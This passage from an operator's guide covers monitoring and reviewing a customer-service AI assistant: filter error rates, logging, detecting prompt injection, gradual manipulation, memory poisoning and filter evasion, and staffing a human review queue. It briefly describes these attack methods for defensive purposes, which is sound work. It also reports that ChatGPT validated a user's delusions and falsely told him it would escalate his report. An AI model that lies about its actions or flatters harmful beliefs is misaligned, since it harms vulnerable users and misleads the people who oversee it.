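Commercial services vary just as widely. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters against rules taken from more than 150 policy documents. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught 53% of the finance violations, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none. Azure's service may still be useful, since a filter built to find hate speech or violence isn't designed to flag insider trading. Some of the researchers work for Virtue AI, which sells its own filters.

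The choice also depends on how much a missed attack matters compared with a refused customer. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran ten models on the same items from seven benchmarks, about half harmful and half harmless. The language model OLMo-2-7B, used as a filter, missed 54.1% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B missed 26.1% and wrongly flagged 15.1%. At those rates, Qwen would catch 56 more attacks a day than OLMo for the invented assistant but refuse about 5,300 more customers, or roughly 95 for each extra attack caught. Hu likewise finds that OLMo is the best choice when harmful content is rare and both errors count equally, despite its poor recall.

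Neither would suit a shop, since even OLMo would refuse 9,800 customers a day. Ordinary questions about toasters should cause fewer false alarms than Hu's benchmarks, because some of those benchmarks contain harmless items chosen to look harmful. Newer models make fewer errors, but OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, which Hu ran for comparison, still missed 19.4% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the harmless ones.

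Small changes to a filter's instructions can make earlier test results invalid. Fomin gave one language model four different instructions for judging messages. The model caught 11% of indirect injections with one instruction and 93% with another, but with the latter it also flagged 18.9% of harmless messages. An operator should therefore repeat its tests whenever the vendor changes either the model or the filter's instructions.

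### What developers publish about their own classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two sets of results for classifiers that guard against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, when the classifiers were run on 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's public chat service. This is a better test of false alarms than a public benchmark because the messages came from real users. The increase is not quite a false positive rate, since some of the 19 may have deserved refusal. With the same increase, the invented assistant would refuse about 380 more conversations a day.

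Anthropic chose the classifiers' blocking thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. The false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on one collection of real multi-turn conversations, and could be as high as 5% on single messages from that collection. An operator can set its own thresholds the same way, using its own traffic and deciding beforehand how many customers it is willing to refuse.

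The later *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four versions of the system by how many serious weaknesses human attackers found per thousand queries and how many queries each version refused during the first week on live traffic. Anthropic counted only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so that innocent queries would not inflate the number of attack queries. The version built for live use was the hardest to break and needed the least compute, with a refusal rate that Anthropic considered acceptable.

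These results come from the company that built the classifiers, and they concern jailbreaks of a general chat service. A retailer cannot use them to estimate how often its Claude-based assistant will give customers the wrong returns period.

### A record-only trial of firewall rules

The second part of Rapidflare's account describes a trial of Google's ready-made firewall rules, each of which looks for the pattern, or signature, of a known web attack in incoming requests. Rapidflare first ran the rules in preview mode, which records matches without blocking requests, and examined what they had matched.

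The filter signatures matched 1,163 times on the company's live and staging systems. The company's own users and internal jobs caused 1,075 of these matches, and the other 88 were real probes by scanners looking for configuration files. Of the 22 signatures that fired, one caught all 88 probes and nothing else, while the other 21 produced only false positives. The overall precision of about 7.6% therefore doesn't describe any individual signature. With blocking turned on, those 21 would have triggered blocks on legitimate requests 1,075 times.

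The failed signatures look for suspicious text in fields where ordinary users would never type it. A database command in an order number field, for example, is almost certainly an attack. But Rapidflare's users paste code and database queries into the chat assistant because they want help with them, and the firewall checked all the text in each request against every signature. The company spent a couple of weeks adding exceptions, each of which worked until somebody pasted something new. The successful signature examined the requested web address, which doesn't contain free text.

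Rapidflare kept that signature, the request limits and a rule that rejects requests not addressed to its official server name. It relies on measures inside the application to stop the attacks the other signatures were meant to catch. For example, its database treats user input as data, never as a command. The company admits that dropping the signatures loses some protection, though its annual outside test covers the same kinds of web attack.

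The trial didn't count attacks that no signature matched, so recall can't be calculated from it. Rapidflare also doesn't publish the total number of requests, so the false positive rate is unknown. The result may be less extreme elsewhere, since appliance shoppers paste less code than electronics engineers. A retailer would have to run its own trial to find out.

### When the filter is down

A filter sometimes returns no verdict, for example because the connection to it times out. The operator has to decide in advance whether the assistant should then answer unchecked messages (failing open) or refuse them (failing closed).

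Rapidflare fails open, arguing that a technical fault in the safety layer should not stop legitimate users from getting answers and that later stages still provide some protection. If the invented assistant's filters went down for an average hour, failing open would expose the model to about 8 harmful attempts, while failing closed would block more than 4,000 harmless conversations.

However, an attacker who finds a way to overload a filter that fails open can effectively switch it off whenever he likes, regardless of how it performs in an average hour. Rapidflare's fallback is also largely unproven, since only 14 of the benchmark's 940 queries reached it, whereas all 940 would have if the filter had been down.

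Failing closed makes more sense when a single bad answer could cause serious or irreversible harm, as with medical advice or large refunds. An operator can also combine failing open and failing closed, so that during an outage the assistant still answers questions about products but cannot use its refund tool. An assistant that fails closed needs a fixed reply that tells users how to reach a person, or they will get only an error message.

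In either case, monitoring must record when the outage began and ended, what caused it and which conversations it affected. It should also show whether the failures cluster around one sender or one kind of message, which could mean someone is causing them deliberately.

If the assistant fails open, the log should mark each affected message as "not checked" and never as "safe". Once the filter works again, the operator can run those messages through it and send anything it flags to the reviewers. If the assistant fails closed, the log should show how many people the assistant refused and, where possible, what they asked.

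Rapidflare says that a spike in "failed safety checks" triggers an alert. The phrase could mean messages the filter rejected or checks that never finished. An operator needs a separate alert for each, because a filter that has stopped working rejects nothing, and a chart of blocked messages would look the same as on a day with few messages to block.

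## Monitoring the live service

An operator can collect many signals, including an alert when a filter fails. The data the assistant records determines what monitoring can find.

### What to record

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so staff who receive a complaint about the heater answer can't reconstruct that answer by asking the assistant again. They need a record of what the visitor saw and of everything used to produce it.

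Zhang and colleagues divide the handling of a request into eight stages. Their stages are meant for assistants that plan their own work and call several tools, so a simple assistant for a shop would skip some. The table applies the stages to a shop and adds details that the shop's staff would need in an investigation.

| Stage | What to record | What it helps staff find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Visitor sends a message | Exact text, time, session, account if there is one, input filter's verdict | What else this visitor wrote; whether the filter checked the message at all |
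| 2. Assistant looks up its tools | List of tools and their versions | Whether it could have issued a refund |
| 3. Assistant retrieves documents and sends the model a combined prompt | Identity, rank, source and date of each document; version of the model and of the operator's instructions | Which review led to a wrong answer |
| 4. Model drafts a reply or requests a tool | The tool and the details the model supplied | Whether the model or the tool made the mistake |
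| 5. Assistant runs the tool | Result, duration, cost, any refusal | Where the money went |
| 6. Assistant assembles the final prompt | Order of the parts | Whether outside text came last |
| 7. Model writes the answer | Full text, output filter's verdict | What the model produced |
| 8. Assistant delivers the answer | The part that reached the visitor; later ratings and complaints | What the visitor could have relied on |

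The texts at stages 7 and 8 differ if a filter working in the background cuts an answer off halfway.

Someone may edit a document after the assistant uses it, so recording its name isn't enough to trace an answer. Zhang and colleagues propose storing a hash (a short code calculated from the text) of each retrieved passage. The hash changes if anyone alters a word, but it can't restore the old wording, so the shop should also keep earlier versions of its pages and reviews.

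Version numbers in the log help staff find the cause of an error faster. For example, if the log shows that the vendor changed the assistant's instructions five minutes before it first quoted a wrong returns period, staff can check that change first.

The log may be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the events the user's side sends with those the analysis system receives. If the widget sent 100,000 messages and the log contains 97,000, a fault or an intruder has removed the other 3,000.

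### What three kinds of attack look like in the logs

Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should expect some attacks to succeed and should watch for them continuously, as security teams already do with laptops and servers. For each of their 14 threat categories, which include prompt injection, gradual manipulation and excessive consumption, they list the stages where an attack appears and the records that could reveal it.

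Prompt injection can arrive in a visitor's message, a retrieved document or the output of a tool. Zhang and colleagues would check messages for phrases meant to cancel earlier instructions, and for punctuation that imitates the boundary between the operator's text and the visitor's. They would check retrieved documents for the same patterns, and also look at the source, author and age. A retrieved review that keeps turning up in conversations with safety violations is suspicious, and so is an unexpected edit to a page. Tool outputs should have a predictable form. A parcel tracker returns a date and a status, so a long passage in the status field, or anything phrased as a command, is a warning sign. They would also record where the assistant places outside text in the final prompt, because models tend to follow whatever comes last.

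Zhang and colleagues use the term "response manipulation" for an attack in which a series of innocent-looking messages slowly leads the model towards something it would have refused at the start. They propose giving every turn a safety score and watching for a sudden or steady fall, measuring how far the model's internal state has moved from its starting point, and recording which earlier messages remain in the prompt. Assistants often shorten long conversations, and a planted instruction may survive the shortening.

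Assistants with long-term memory need additional logging, because an attacker can plant a false entry that influences later conversations. The log should record who changed each memory entry, which entries the assistant used for an answer, and how much of the prompt came from untrusted sources. If an assistant adapts to user ratings, attackers can use automated accounts to reward lax answers and penalise refusals. Signs of this are higher ratings for less safe answers, sudden surges of praise, and a people-pleasing tone in the assistant's answers on restricted subjects.

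Excessive consumption covers attacks that slow the service down or run up its bill. Signs of oversized messages include jumps in message length, server errors and the time the system takes to split text into tokens, the small units a model reads. Some requests send the model into a loop, which an operator can detect by counting steps, looking for repeated tool requests, or flagging any request that uses more than, say, 100,000 tokens. Others trigger a large number of tool calls, which an operator can detect by logging the number of calls per message, the cost of each tool and the length of the queue.

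The last variant defeats caching, the reuse of stored results for repeated questions. An attacker adds a new random string to the same question each time, so the system treats it as new. The share of requests served from the cache might then fall from 40% to 2%, while the number of nearly identical messages rises. Zhang and colleagues would also flag users who cost far more than average without completing more tasks.

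The scheme is a proposal from a position paper, and its thresholds are examples. A shop could not collect all the signals it calls for. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the vendor normally can't see the model's internal state. Some of the other signals would be noisy. For example, a search for commands would flag many honest reviewers, because product reviews often contain commands such as "don't buy the cheaper one". It would also miss the review that misled the heater customer, which contained no command.

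### Six categories for finding gaps

No attacker caused the heater answer, and a list of attacks is little help in finding such problems. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring by purpose into six categories, which an operator can use to look for gaps. All the examples in the table except the last are for a shop.

| Category | Main question | Possible signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to a fixed list of questions each morning |
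| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times, filter outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Visitors who complain, repeat a question or ask for a person |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | The signals in the previous section |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and rules? | Chats that open without the notice that the visitor is talking to AI |
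| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Harm to outsiders, such as workers whose employers followed MyCity's advice on tips |

An operator who used only the scheme by Zhang and colleagues would cover security well. The operator would also cover parts of operations and functionality, since the scheme includes excessive consumption and model drift, a change in the traffic or the system over time. The scheme has little on human factors, the category that includes the case of the distressed man at the pharmacy.

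Rao and colleagues found that security made up a larger share of the papers they reviewed than of the remarks at their workshops, where attendees talked more about human factors. They suggest that human-factors monitoring may be relatively understudied.

The categories overlap, and they don't settle how much monitoring is enough. For each one, an operator can either name a signal to monitor or write down why it needs none. A small shop could reasonably decide it needs no signal for large-scale impacts, but a city government could not.

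### From one message to the whole service

A monitor can examine a single message, a conversation, an account or the whole service, and some problems are visible at only one of these levels.

Within a single message, an attacker may insert invisible characters into a forbidden word so that a filter no longer recognises it. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing each message with a cleaned-up copy and counting the tokens per character, because broken-up words produce unusually many. Harmless messages in less common languages also tend to produce more tokens, so the monitor should compare each message with others in the same language.

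Gradual changes are visible only across a conversation's messages. Suppose a safety score runs from 0 to 1 and the filter blocks anything below 0.5. Five successive messages that score 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55 all pass, although the steady fall deserves attention. Distress can also build up gradually. The man at the pharmacy might ask about a late parcel, then mention that he hasn't slept for days, then write that it no longer matters when the parcel comes, which a monitor that checks only the last message might classify as patience.

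A monitor can detect that someone has tried twenty jailbreaks in twenty short chats only if it can connect the chats. Requiring a login makes this easy. Without one, an attacker can keep changing sessions and IP addresses, and a whole university may share a single address. It is also hard to connect a banned user's new account to the old one.

Some errors look normal in each conversation. The sixty customers who received the wrong returns period each had a friendly chat and left satisfied. A monitor could find the error by collecting every answer that mentions returns and flagging any number of days other than 30, which the retailer has to supply. It would also flag "your refund will arrive within 5 days", but a person could quickly dismiss that. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for retrieval, where a single document that dominates the results in unrelated conversations may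 have been planted.

### Checking before or after the answer

A check that runs before the answer makes every visitor wait, and each false alarm may cause the assistant to refuse a customer. A check that runs afterwards can read the whole conversation and use a slower model, but it can only limit the damage from an answer already sent.

The number of false alarms often determines whether a check should run before or after the assistant answers. If a check would wrongly refuse 1,000 customers a day when run before the answer, running it afterwards avoids those refusals but still leaves 1,000 flags a day to deal with.

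The wait for checks matters less for some products. OpenAI describes an image generator that checks the request and any input images, then the finished picture before showing it. A user who has already waited for a picture may not mind waiting a little longer, whereas a chat user expects text almost immediately.

A shop can check different parts of a conversation at different times. It can check a refund before sending the money and review the wording of the accompanying message later. It needs to check for signs of distress before the assistant answers, because it can't contact an anonymous visitor who has left. This check can add a helpline number and an offer to speak to a person without blocking the answer, so a false alarm only adds an unnecessary line to the reply.

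### Why most flags are false

Suppose a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate examines the invented assistant's 100,000 answered conversations, 10 of which are harmful. It flags 9 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.9%. Precision is again low because so few of the conversations are harmful.

A second check can re-examine the flagged conversations. If it also has a recall of 90% and wrongly keeps 5% of the harmless ones, about 58 remain flagged.

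| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All answered conversations | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first check | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second check | about 8 | about 50 | 14% |

The second check cuts the human reviewers' queue from 1,009 cases a day to 58. It removes about 950 false alarms and misses roughly one harmful conversation. Because it runs on only 1% of the traffic, the operator can use a larger model and give it the full conversation and the shop's policies.

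The calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, which may be too optimistic. Both might wrongly flag a question about whether drain cleaner could burn a child's skin, for the same reason. If the second check kept 40% of the false alarms instead of 5%, about 400 would remain and precision would be only 2%. The operator should therefore measure the second check's false positive rate on conversations that the first has flagged, because the rate on ordinary traffic will be misleadingly low.

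The conversations that the second check dismisses are worth sampling. About 0.9 of the 951 dismissed each day are harmful, a rate more than nine times that of the traffic as a whole. Someone who read 50 dismissed conversations a day would find a harmful one about every three weeks, compared with about every 200 days if the 50 were drawn from all the answered conversations.

### Precision in a real system

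Few companies publish figures on how such classifiers perform in live use. OpenAI (2026) released a model card, a public description of a model and its tests, for a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images. The card covers live evaluation and explains how to interpret precision in that setting.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the classifier on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this follows from the first result. If 52 flags include as many abusive images as 100 did before, precision rises by a factor of 100/52, or about 1.9. These figures don't establish the precision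 itself, which could have risen from 1% to 1.9% or from 40% to 77%.

Two companies that tried the classifier early gave absolute figures. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, a figure that excludes lower-confidence flags. invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, though the number of bans may differ from the number of correct flags.

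Both figures are well above the 14% in the two-stage example, but a shop shouldn't expect to match them. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with 90% recall can reach 72% only if it flags no more than about 1 in 29,000 harmless conversations.

An average can also hide the classifier's poor performance on one group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

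A text monitor could have a similar gap between languages. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful messages in English and 60% in Estonian, and 95% of the harmful messages are in English and the rest are in Estonian. Overall recall is then 88.5%, close to the English figure, so the operator would see the gap only by measuring recall separately for each language.

### Rapidflare's spam wave

Gambling spam sent to an assistant on a Rapidflare customer's public marketing site shows how a pattern can continue for weeks without setting off an alert. Over about a month, the assistant received around a thousand messages built from one template: a rotating web domain in brackets, a phrase about gambling or search-engine tricks, and usually a random number.

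Rapidflare believes the sender hoped the assistant would repeat a domain in a transcript that search engines could find, or that the site would store the message somewhere searchable. Even if neither happened, the sender lost very little by trying.

No alert fired, but Rapidflare's customer-success staff, who help customers use the product, noticed the strange messages during a routine check of the assistant's usage. Rapidflare says that traffic didn't spike, that blocked requests stayed below the alert threshold, and that this customer's assistant didn't have the company's bot check, which was introduced later. A calculation using the invented assistant shows why these signals didn't trigger an alert.

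A thousand messages a month is about 33 a day. Rapidflare doesn't give the customer's normal traffic, but if it were 100,000 conversations a day, 33 extra messages would be an increase of 0.03%. The daily count would vary by about 300 through chance alone.

Blocked requests are fewer, so an increase of 33 would be easier to notice. The invented assistant's filters block 290 messages a day. If they had also blocked all 33 spam messages, the count would have risen to 323, which is too low to trigger an alert set at twice the usual number, or 580.

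Rapidflare's alerts also cover repeated identical messages and unexpected origins. The random numbers and changing domains in the spam probably made most messages unique. The spam seemed to come from home internet connections, so its origins would have looked much like ordinary visitors'. Limits on requests per address do little if a sender uses many addresses.

The bot check would have been the most useful signal, but the customer didn't have it. There were therefore no reports of bots, just as there are no reports of blocked messages when a filter fails. An operator can set an alert for any site that sends no bot-check results at all.

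A narrower count would also have helped. If a monitor replaces every domain and number with a placeholder before comparing messages, the template becomes obvious, and its daily count rises from roughly zero to 33. The 99% similarity threshold that Zhang and colleagues give as an example might have missed the spam because the phrases varied. However, an operator with 200 narrow counts, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, would get about two false alarms a day.

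Repeated templates and missing data are common enough for an operator to prepare for them in advance. Rapidflare concludes that teams learn about new patterns only by encountering them, and then add alerts for the next time, but this is true of only some patterns.

To stop the spam, Rapidflare moved the customer to its full set of controls. It gives most of the credit to reCAPTCHA v3, a Google service that scores a visitor's behaviour between 0 and 1 without showing a puzzle. The visitor's browser receives a token, and Rapidflare's server sends it to Google for verification on every request. The server rejects tokens that belong to another site or score too low, and accepts each token only once. According to Rapidflare, many websites make the mistake of checking only that a token is present.

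Bot traffic then fell and the usage figures returned to normal. Rapidflare doesn't publish counts from before and after the change, or say how many real visitors the bot check turned away.

### What to keep and who may read it

The staff found the spam in conversation logs, which also contain ordinary visitors' messages. People type names, addresses and order numbers into a chat window, and those using a pharmacy's assistant describe their illnesses. An attendee at the NIST workshops asked how to review system logs "in a privacy preserving manner", and Rao and colleagues list the risk to privacy as a barrier to monitoring.

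An operator can reduce that risk by setting a separate retention period for each type of record. The periods below are examples for the retailer, not legal limits.

| Record | Kept for | Who may read it | Could totals replace it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text of ordinary conversations | 120 days | Reviewers, for a random sample; customer service, after a complaint | Not for complaints |
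| Flagged conversations | Until the case and any dispute are over | The reviewer and whoever decides the case | No |
| Document identities, versions and filter verdicts | One year | Technical staff | Partly |
| Internet addresses and session identifiers | 30 days | Security staff | Mostly, once an investigation is over |
| Daily totals | Indefinitely | Anyone in the company | Already totals |

The returns example is the reason for keeping the log for 120 days. The customer with the toaster came back after a month, so a log that kept conversations for only 30 days might already have deleted his. Other customers who believed they had 90 days to return an item might complain three months after the chat. If the log had gone back only a week, the staff who found the spam would have seen about 230 of the thousand messages and could not have told when it began.

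Longer storage also exposes more people if someone steals the logs. EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary for its purpose, but it doesn't set a fixed number of days. The retailer also has to agree on storage periods with the vendor and the model developer, because deleting its own copy doesn't delete theirs.

Most people who work with the logs don't need users' names. The vendor can replace each account name with a code that stays the same across conversations, so a monitor can still recognise a persistent attacker. Only a few staff should be able to link the code to a person, and the system should record each time they do. Codes don't guarantee anonymity. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents which warns that timestamps and activity details could identify a user even when the identifier reveals nothing. For example, a message about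 a late delivery to a named village may be enough to identify the sender.

Aggregate analysis can replace some of staff's reading of conversations. Software groups conversations by subject and shows staff only the size and a general description of each group. Rao and colleagues distinguish tools that release aggregated findings like these from tools that stay inside one organisation and rely on other safeguards. They also quote a description of the problem as a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off".

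The trade-off depends on what the operator is looking for. Totals are enough to track costs, outages and response times. They might also have revealed the spam, since a thousand gambling messages would form a conspicuous group on an electronics site. But a group of one or two may describe an identifiable person, so the software should hide groups below a minimum size, such as 20. Ten harmful conversations a day on ten different subjects would then all be hidden, and someone would still have to read individual conversations to find them.

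## Staffing and running the human review queue

A monitor can flag a thousand conversations in a day, but a person needs several minutes to read one. So the operator has to decide how many reviewers to employ, which conversations to send them and which ones they read first. After a few months, the operator also has to check that the reviewers are still reading carefully.

### Four ways into the queue

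Most cases come from automatic flags. In the two-stage example, monitoring sends reviewers 58 conversations a day, about 8 of them harmful. Cases also come from user reports, from appeals by people the assistant refused or the operator banned, and from a random sample of all conversations.

User reports can reveal harm that no monitor looks for, provided they reach someone who can act. In spring 2025, ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading a user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts with Brooks's permission. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him it would "escalate this conversation internally" for OpenAI to review. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times and described the psychological harm. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher,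 told Fortune (2025) that most of the replies were generic or misdirected, such as advice on personalisation settings. Support staff didn't escalate the case to the team responsible for user safety.

A shop can avoid the first failure with a report button that opens a case and shows the visitor a reference number. It should also instruct the assistant never to claim that it has passed a conversation on, and test this by typing a complaint and looking for the case in the queue. To avoid the second failure, the shop should give customer service staff a short list of complaints they must forward to the reviewers, such as any that mention self-harm.

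The number of appeals is a poor measure of how many harmless messages the filters block. The invented assistant's filters block 100 harmless messages a day. If 4% of those customers appeal, reviewers get four cases, and the other 96 customers probably go elsewhere or telephone the shop. A reviewer who banned someone shouldn't decide that person's appeal.

The random sample is the only inflow that shows what share of unflagged conversations have problems, because flags, reports and appeals all depend on a person or program noticing something wrong.

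According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report republished by Khaleej Times, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. It wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and the company didn't see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate, reported by Platformer, that 0.15% of users express suicidal intent in a given week. At that rate, a week's conversations from about 2,000 randomly chosen users would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such person. The share may have been different earlier, but OpenAI had the resources to review a sample of a few thousand users.

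### What a random sample can find

If a fault affects a share *p* of conversations, a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this to a reviewer who reads 100 conversations a day.

| Share of conversations with the fault | Chance of at least one in a day's sample of 100 | Conversations needed for a 95% chance | Days needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
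| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 2,995 | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 29,956 | 300 |

With a sample of this size, reviewers find a common fault within days and a fairly rare one within a month. Such a sample is a poor way to find the hypothetical assistant's 10 harmful conversations a day, because they are only 1 in 10,000.

These figures also assume that reviewers recognise the fault when they see it. If they notice it only 80% of the time, they must read 3,744 conversations instead of 2,995 to have the same chance of catching a fault that affects 1 in 1,000. Even after reviewers find no fault in 3,000 conversations, 100 conversations a day could still contain one, for the same reason that Rapidflare's perfect score did not rule out failures.

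Dividing the sample by subject makes it much more useful. The sixty conversations that gave customers the wrong returns period were among 700,000 that week, so a plain random sample would almost certainly have missed them. If 2,000 of the week's conversations mentioned returns, 3% of those contained the error, and a reviewer who read a random 100 of them would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. An operator could rotate the subject each week and keep part of the sample random to catch problems nobody has thought of.

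When the queue is overloaded, reviewing sampled conversations is the easiest work to drop because nobody is waiting for the result. Dropping it also makes monitoring look better than it is, since reviewers then find only problems that monitoring flagged or somebody complained about. The operator should reserve fixed hours for this review.

Sampling reduces privacy somewhat, because reviewers read the conversations of people who did nothing unusual. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. That work has a different purpose from safety review but involves much the same reading. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* adds that OpenAI first filters out names, addresses and telephone numbers. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter can miss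 unusual identifying details, particularly in short conversations. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote confidential.

OpenAI did not directly answer when asked whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts. It later pointed to a page that mentions that people may review content to improve the model. A shop could say in the chat window itself that staff read some conversations.

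### Reading before or after the answer

A reviewer can approve an assistant's answer or action in advance, or read the conversation later. Approving every answer is impractical on a busy public site. At one minute each, reviewing 100,000 conversations a day would take 1,667 hours, or 278 reviewers with 6 productive hours each.

Holding only the flagged answers isn't much better. If the first monitoring check held back every answer it flagged, about 1,000 visitors a day would wait for a reviewer, 99% of them for a harmless answer, and most would leave before it came.

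Prior approval works for rare actions that can wait. If the assistant prepares 30 refunds a day above a set limit, and each takes 3 minutes to check, the reviews take an hour and a half a day. The customer can leave an email address and get the decision the next morning.

Human review also works for fixed replies to high-stakes questions. A reviewer can spend an hour checking the reply about bathroom heaters against the manual before any visitor sees it. The shop needs to repeat the review whenever the product or the policy changes.

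Everything else gets its review afterwards. Speed still matters then, because the assistant may be repeating the mistake to other visitors.

### How many reviewers

At 10 minutes a case, reviewing 58 flags a day takes 9.7 hours. Two reviewers with 6 productive hours each have 12 hours, enough for 72 cases, so they appear to have time to spare. Without the second automatic check, reviewing the roughly 1,000 flags would take about 28 reviewers.

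The other inflows use up the spare time. The table adds plausible numbers for the invented assistant. Sampled conversations take only 2 minutes each because most are short and ordinary.

| Inflow | Cases a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic flags | 58 | 10 | 9.7 |
| User reports | 6 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Appeals | 4 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Random sample | 100 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Total | 168 | | 14.7 |

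The operator therefore needs three reviewers on duty. If the queue runs every day of the year and each employee works 220 days, the operator must employ five people to keep three on duty. A budget based only on the number of flags and a five-day week would have allowed for two reviewers.

Some cases also take far longer than the average of 10 minutes. The Brooks transcripts contain over a million words, which would take one person 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute, or about eleven working days. Reading only the flagged message would be quick but could miss the problem. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes research by the neuropsychiatrist Tom Pollak suggesting that the danger often develops over long conversations, as a chatbot keeps validating a user's distorted thinking. A workable compromise is to read the beginning, the end and the passages around each flag, and to let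 the reviewer take an hour when those passages look bad.

The largest services could not realistically hire enough reviewers to read every worrying conversation. With more than 800 million weekly users, OpenAI's 0.15% comes to about 1.2 million people a week. Spending ten minutes on each would take 200,000 hours, which would need about 6,700 reviewers with 30 productive hours a week. But OpenAI has said that its mental health figures may change significantly, and members of its advisory council on wellbeing told the *Observer*, in an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, that they didn't know how the company had arrived at the figure for psychosis and mania. Even if the true number were a tenth as large, automatic checks would have to choose most of what reviewers read.

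### When more cases arrive than reviewers can close

Suppose the retailer has only two reviewers, who together close 72 flagged cases a day, and a new product causes 90 to arrive each day. The backlog grows by 18 a day and reaches 540 after 30 days. If the reviewers take cases in order of arrival, a new one then waits 540 ÷ 72 = 7.5 days.

The backlog lasts long after its cause has gone. If arrivals return to 58 a day, the reviewers reduce the backlog by only 14 cases a day and need about 39 days to clear it. A third reviewer would cut that to 11 days, which is a good reason to have trained staff in another department who can help for a fortnight.

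Chance alone causes smaller backlogs. If cases arrive independently at an average of 58 a day, more than 72 will arrive on about one day a month. At an average of 70, which is still below capacity, that happens on more than a third of days. Real cases also come in clusters, since one faulty document or one persistent spammer can produce dozens of flags. An operator that staffs for the average will therefore often fall behind.

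The easiest remedy is to review each of those clusters as a group. If 30 of the 90 flags come from the same spam template, a reviewer can read three of them, confirm the pattern and close the rest together. The reviewer should log that nobody read the other 27 individually, in case one of them was an exception.

### Urgent cases, time limits and nights

A wait of 7.5 days is tolerable for an appeal against a refused poem but could be disastrous if someone has written that he intends to hurt his sister on Friday. Reading urgent cases first solves most of this problem and delays routine cases only slightly. Suppose 4 of the 90 daily cases are urgent. If the reviewers read those 4 immediately and use the rest of their daily capacity to read 68 routine cases, then after 30 days a new routine case waits 7.9 days instead of 7.5.

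The monitoring that flags a case usually also sets its urgency, and it can be wrong. An urgent case misjudged as routine waits a little longer than it would without prioritization, and may wait indefinitely if other urgent cases keep arriving. A time limit for every type of case prevents this, because a case moves up the queue as it approaches its limit, whatever its original priority.

The limits below are examples for a retailer, and they cover the first reading rather than the final decision.

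| Type of case | First reading within | Nights and weekends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone may be in immediate danger | 15 minutes | Person on call |
| Assistant is giving away money or personal data | 1 hour | Person on call, who can switch off the tool |
| Wrong answer that other visitors may be getting | 4 working hours | Waits, unless the error could injure someone |
| Appeal | 2 working days | Waits |
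| Random sample | 7 days | Waits |

If reviewers work from nine to five on weekdays, they cover 40 of the week's 168 hours. A case that arrives just after five on Friday waits 64 hours for review. According to The Decoder's account of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, OpenAI's human reviewers can bring in the police when they find an immediate risk of serious physical harm. They can do so only after someone has read the conversation.

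Keeping one person at a desk day and night takes about five employees. Most operators would instead have a reviewer on call at home and have the system phone them only for the first two types of case. This depends on keeping false alarms fairly rare. A reviewer who is woken twice a week will get up and read the conversation, but will soon silence the phone if it rings eight times a night. The operator should therefore set a stricter threshold for calls than for ordinary flags, and review the cases just below it the next morning to see whether it is too strict.

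A small pharmacy may have no staff to call on overnight. Its assistant can still give a distressed visitor a helpline number, but it shouldn't offer a conversation with a member of staff until one is available.

### How review turns into sign-off

A queue can meet all its time limits while the reviewers approve nearly everything they see. Overload is one cause. If a manager made two reviewers clear all 1,009 flags from the first check in their 12 hours, the daily report would show an empty queue, but the reviewers would have had only 43 seconds for each flag, enough to read about 180 words.

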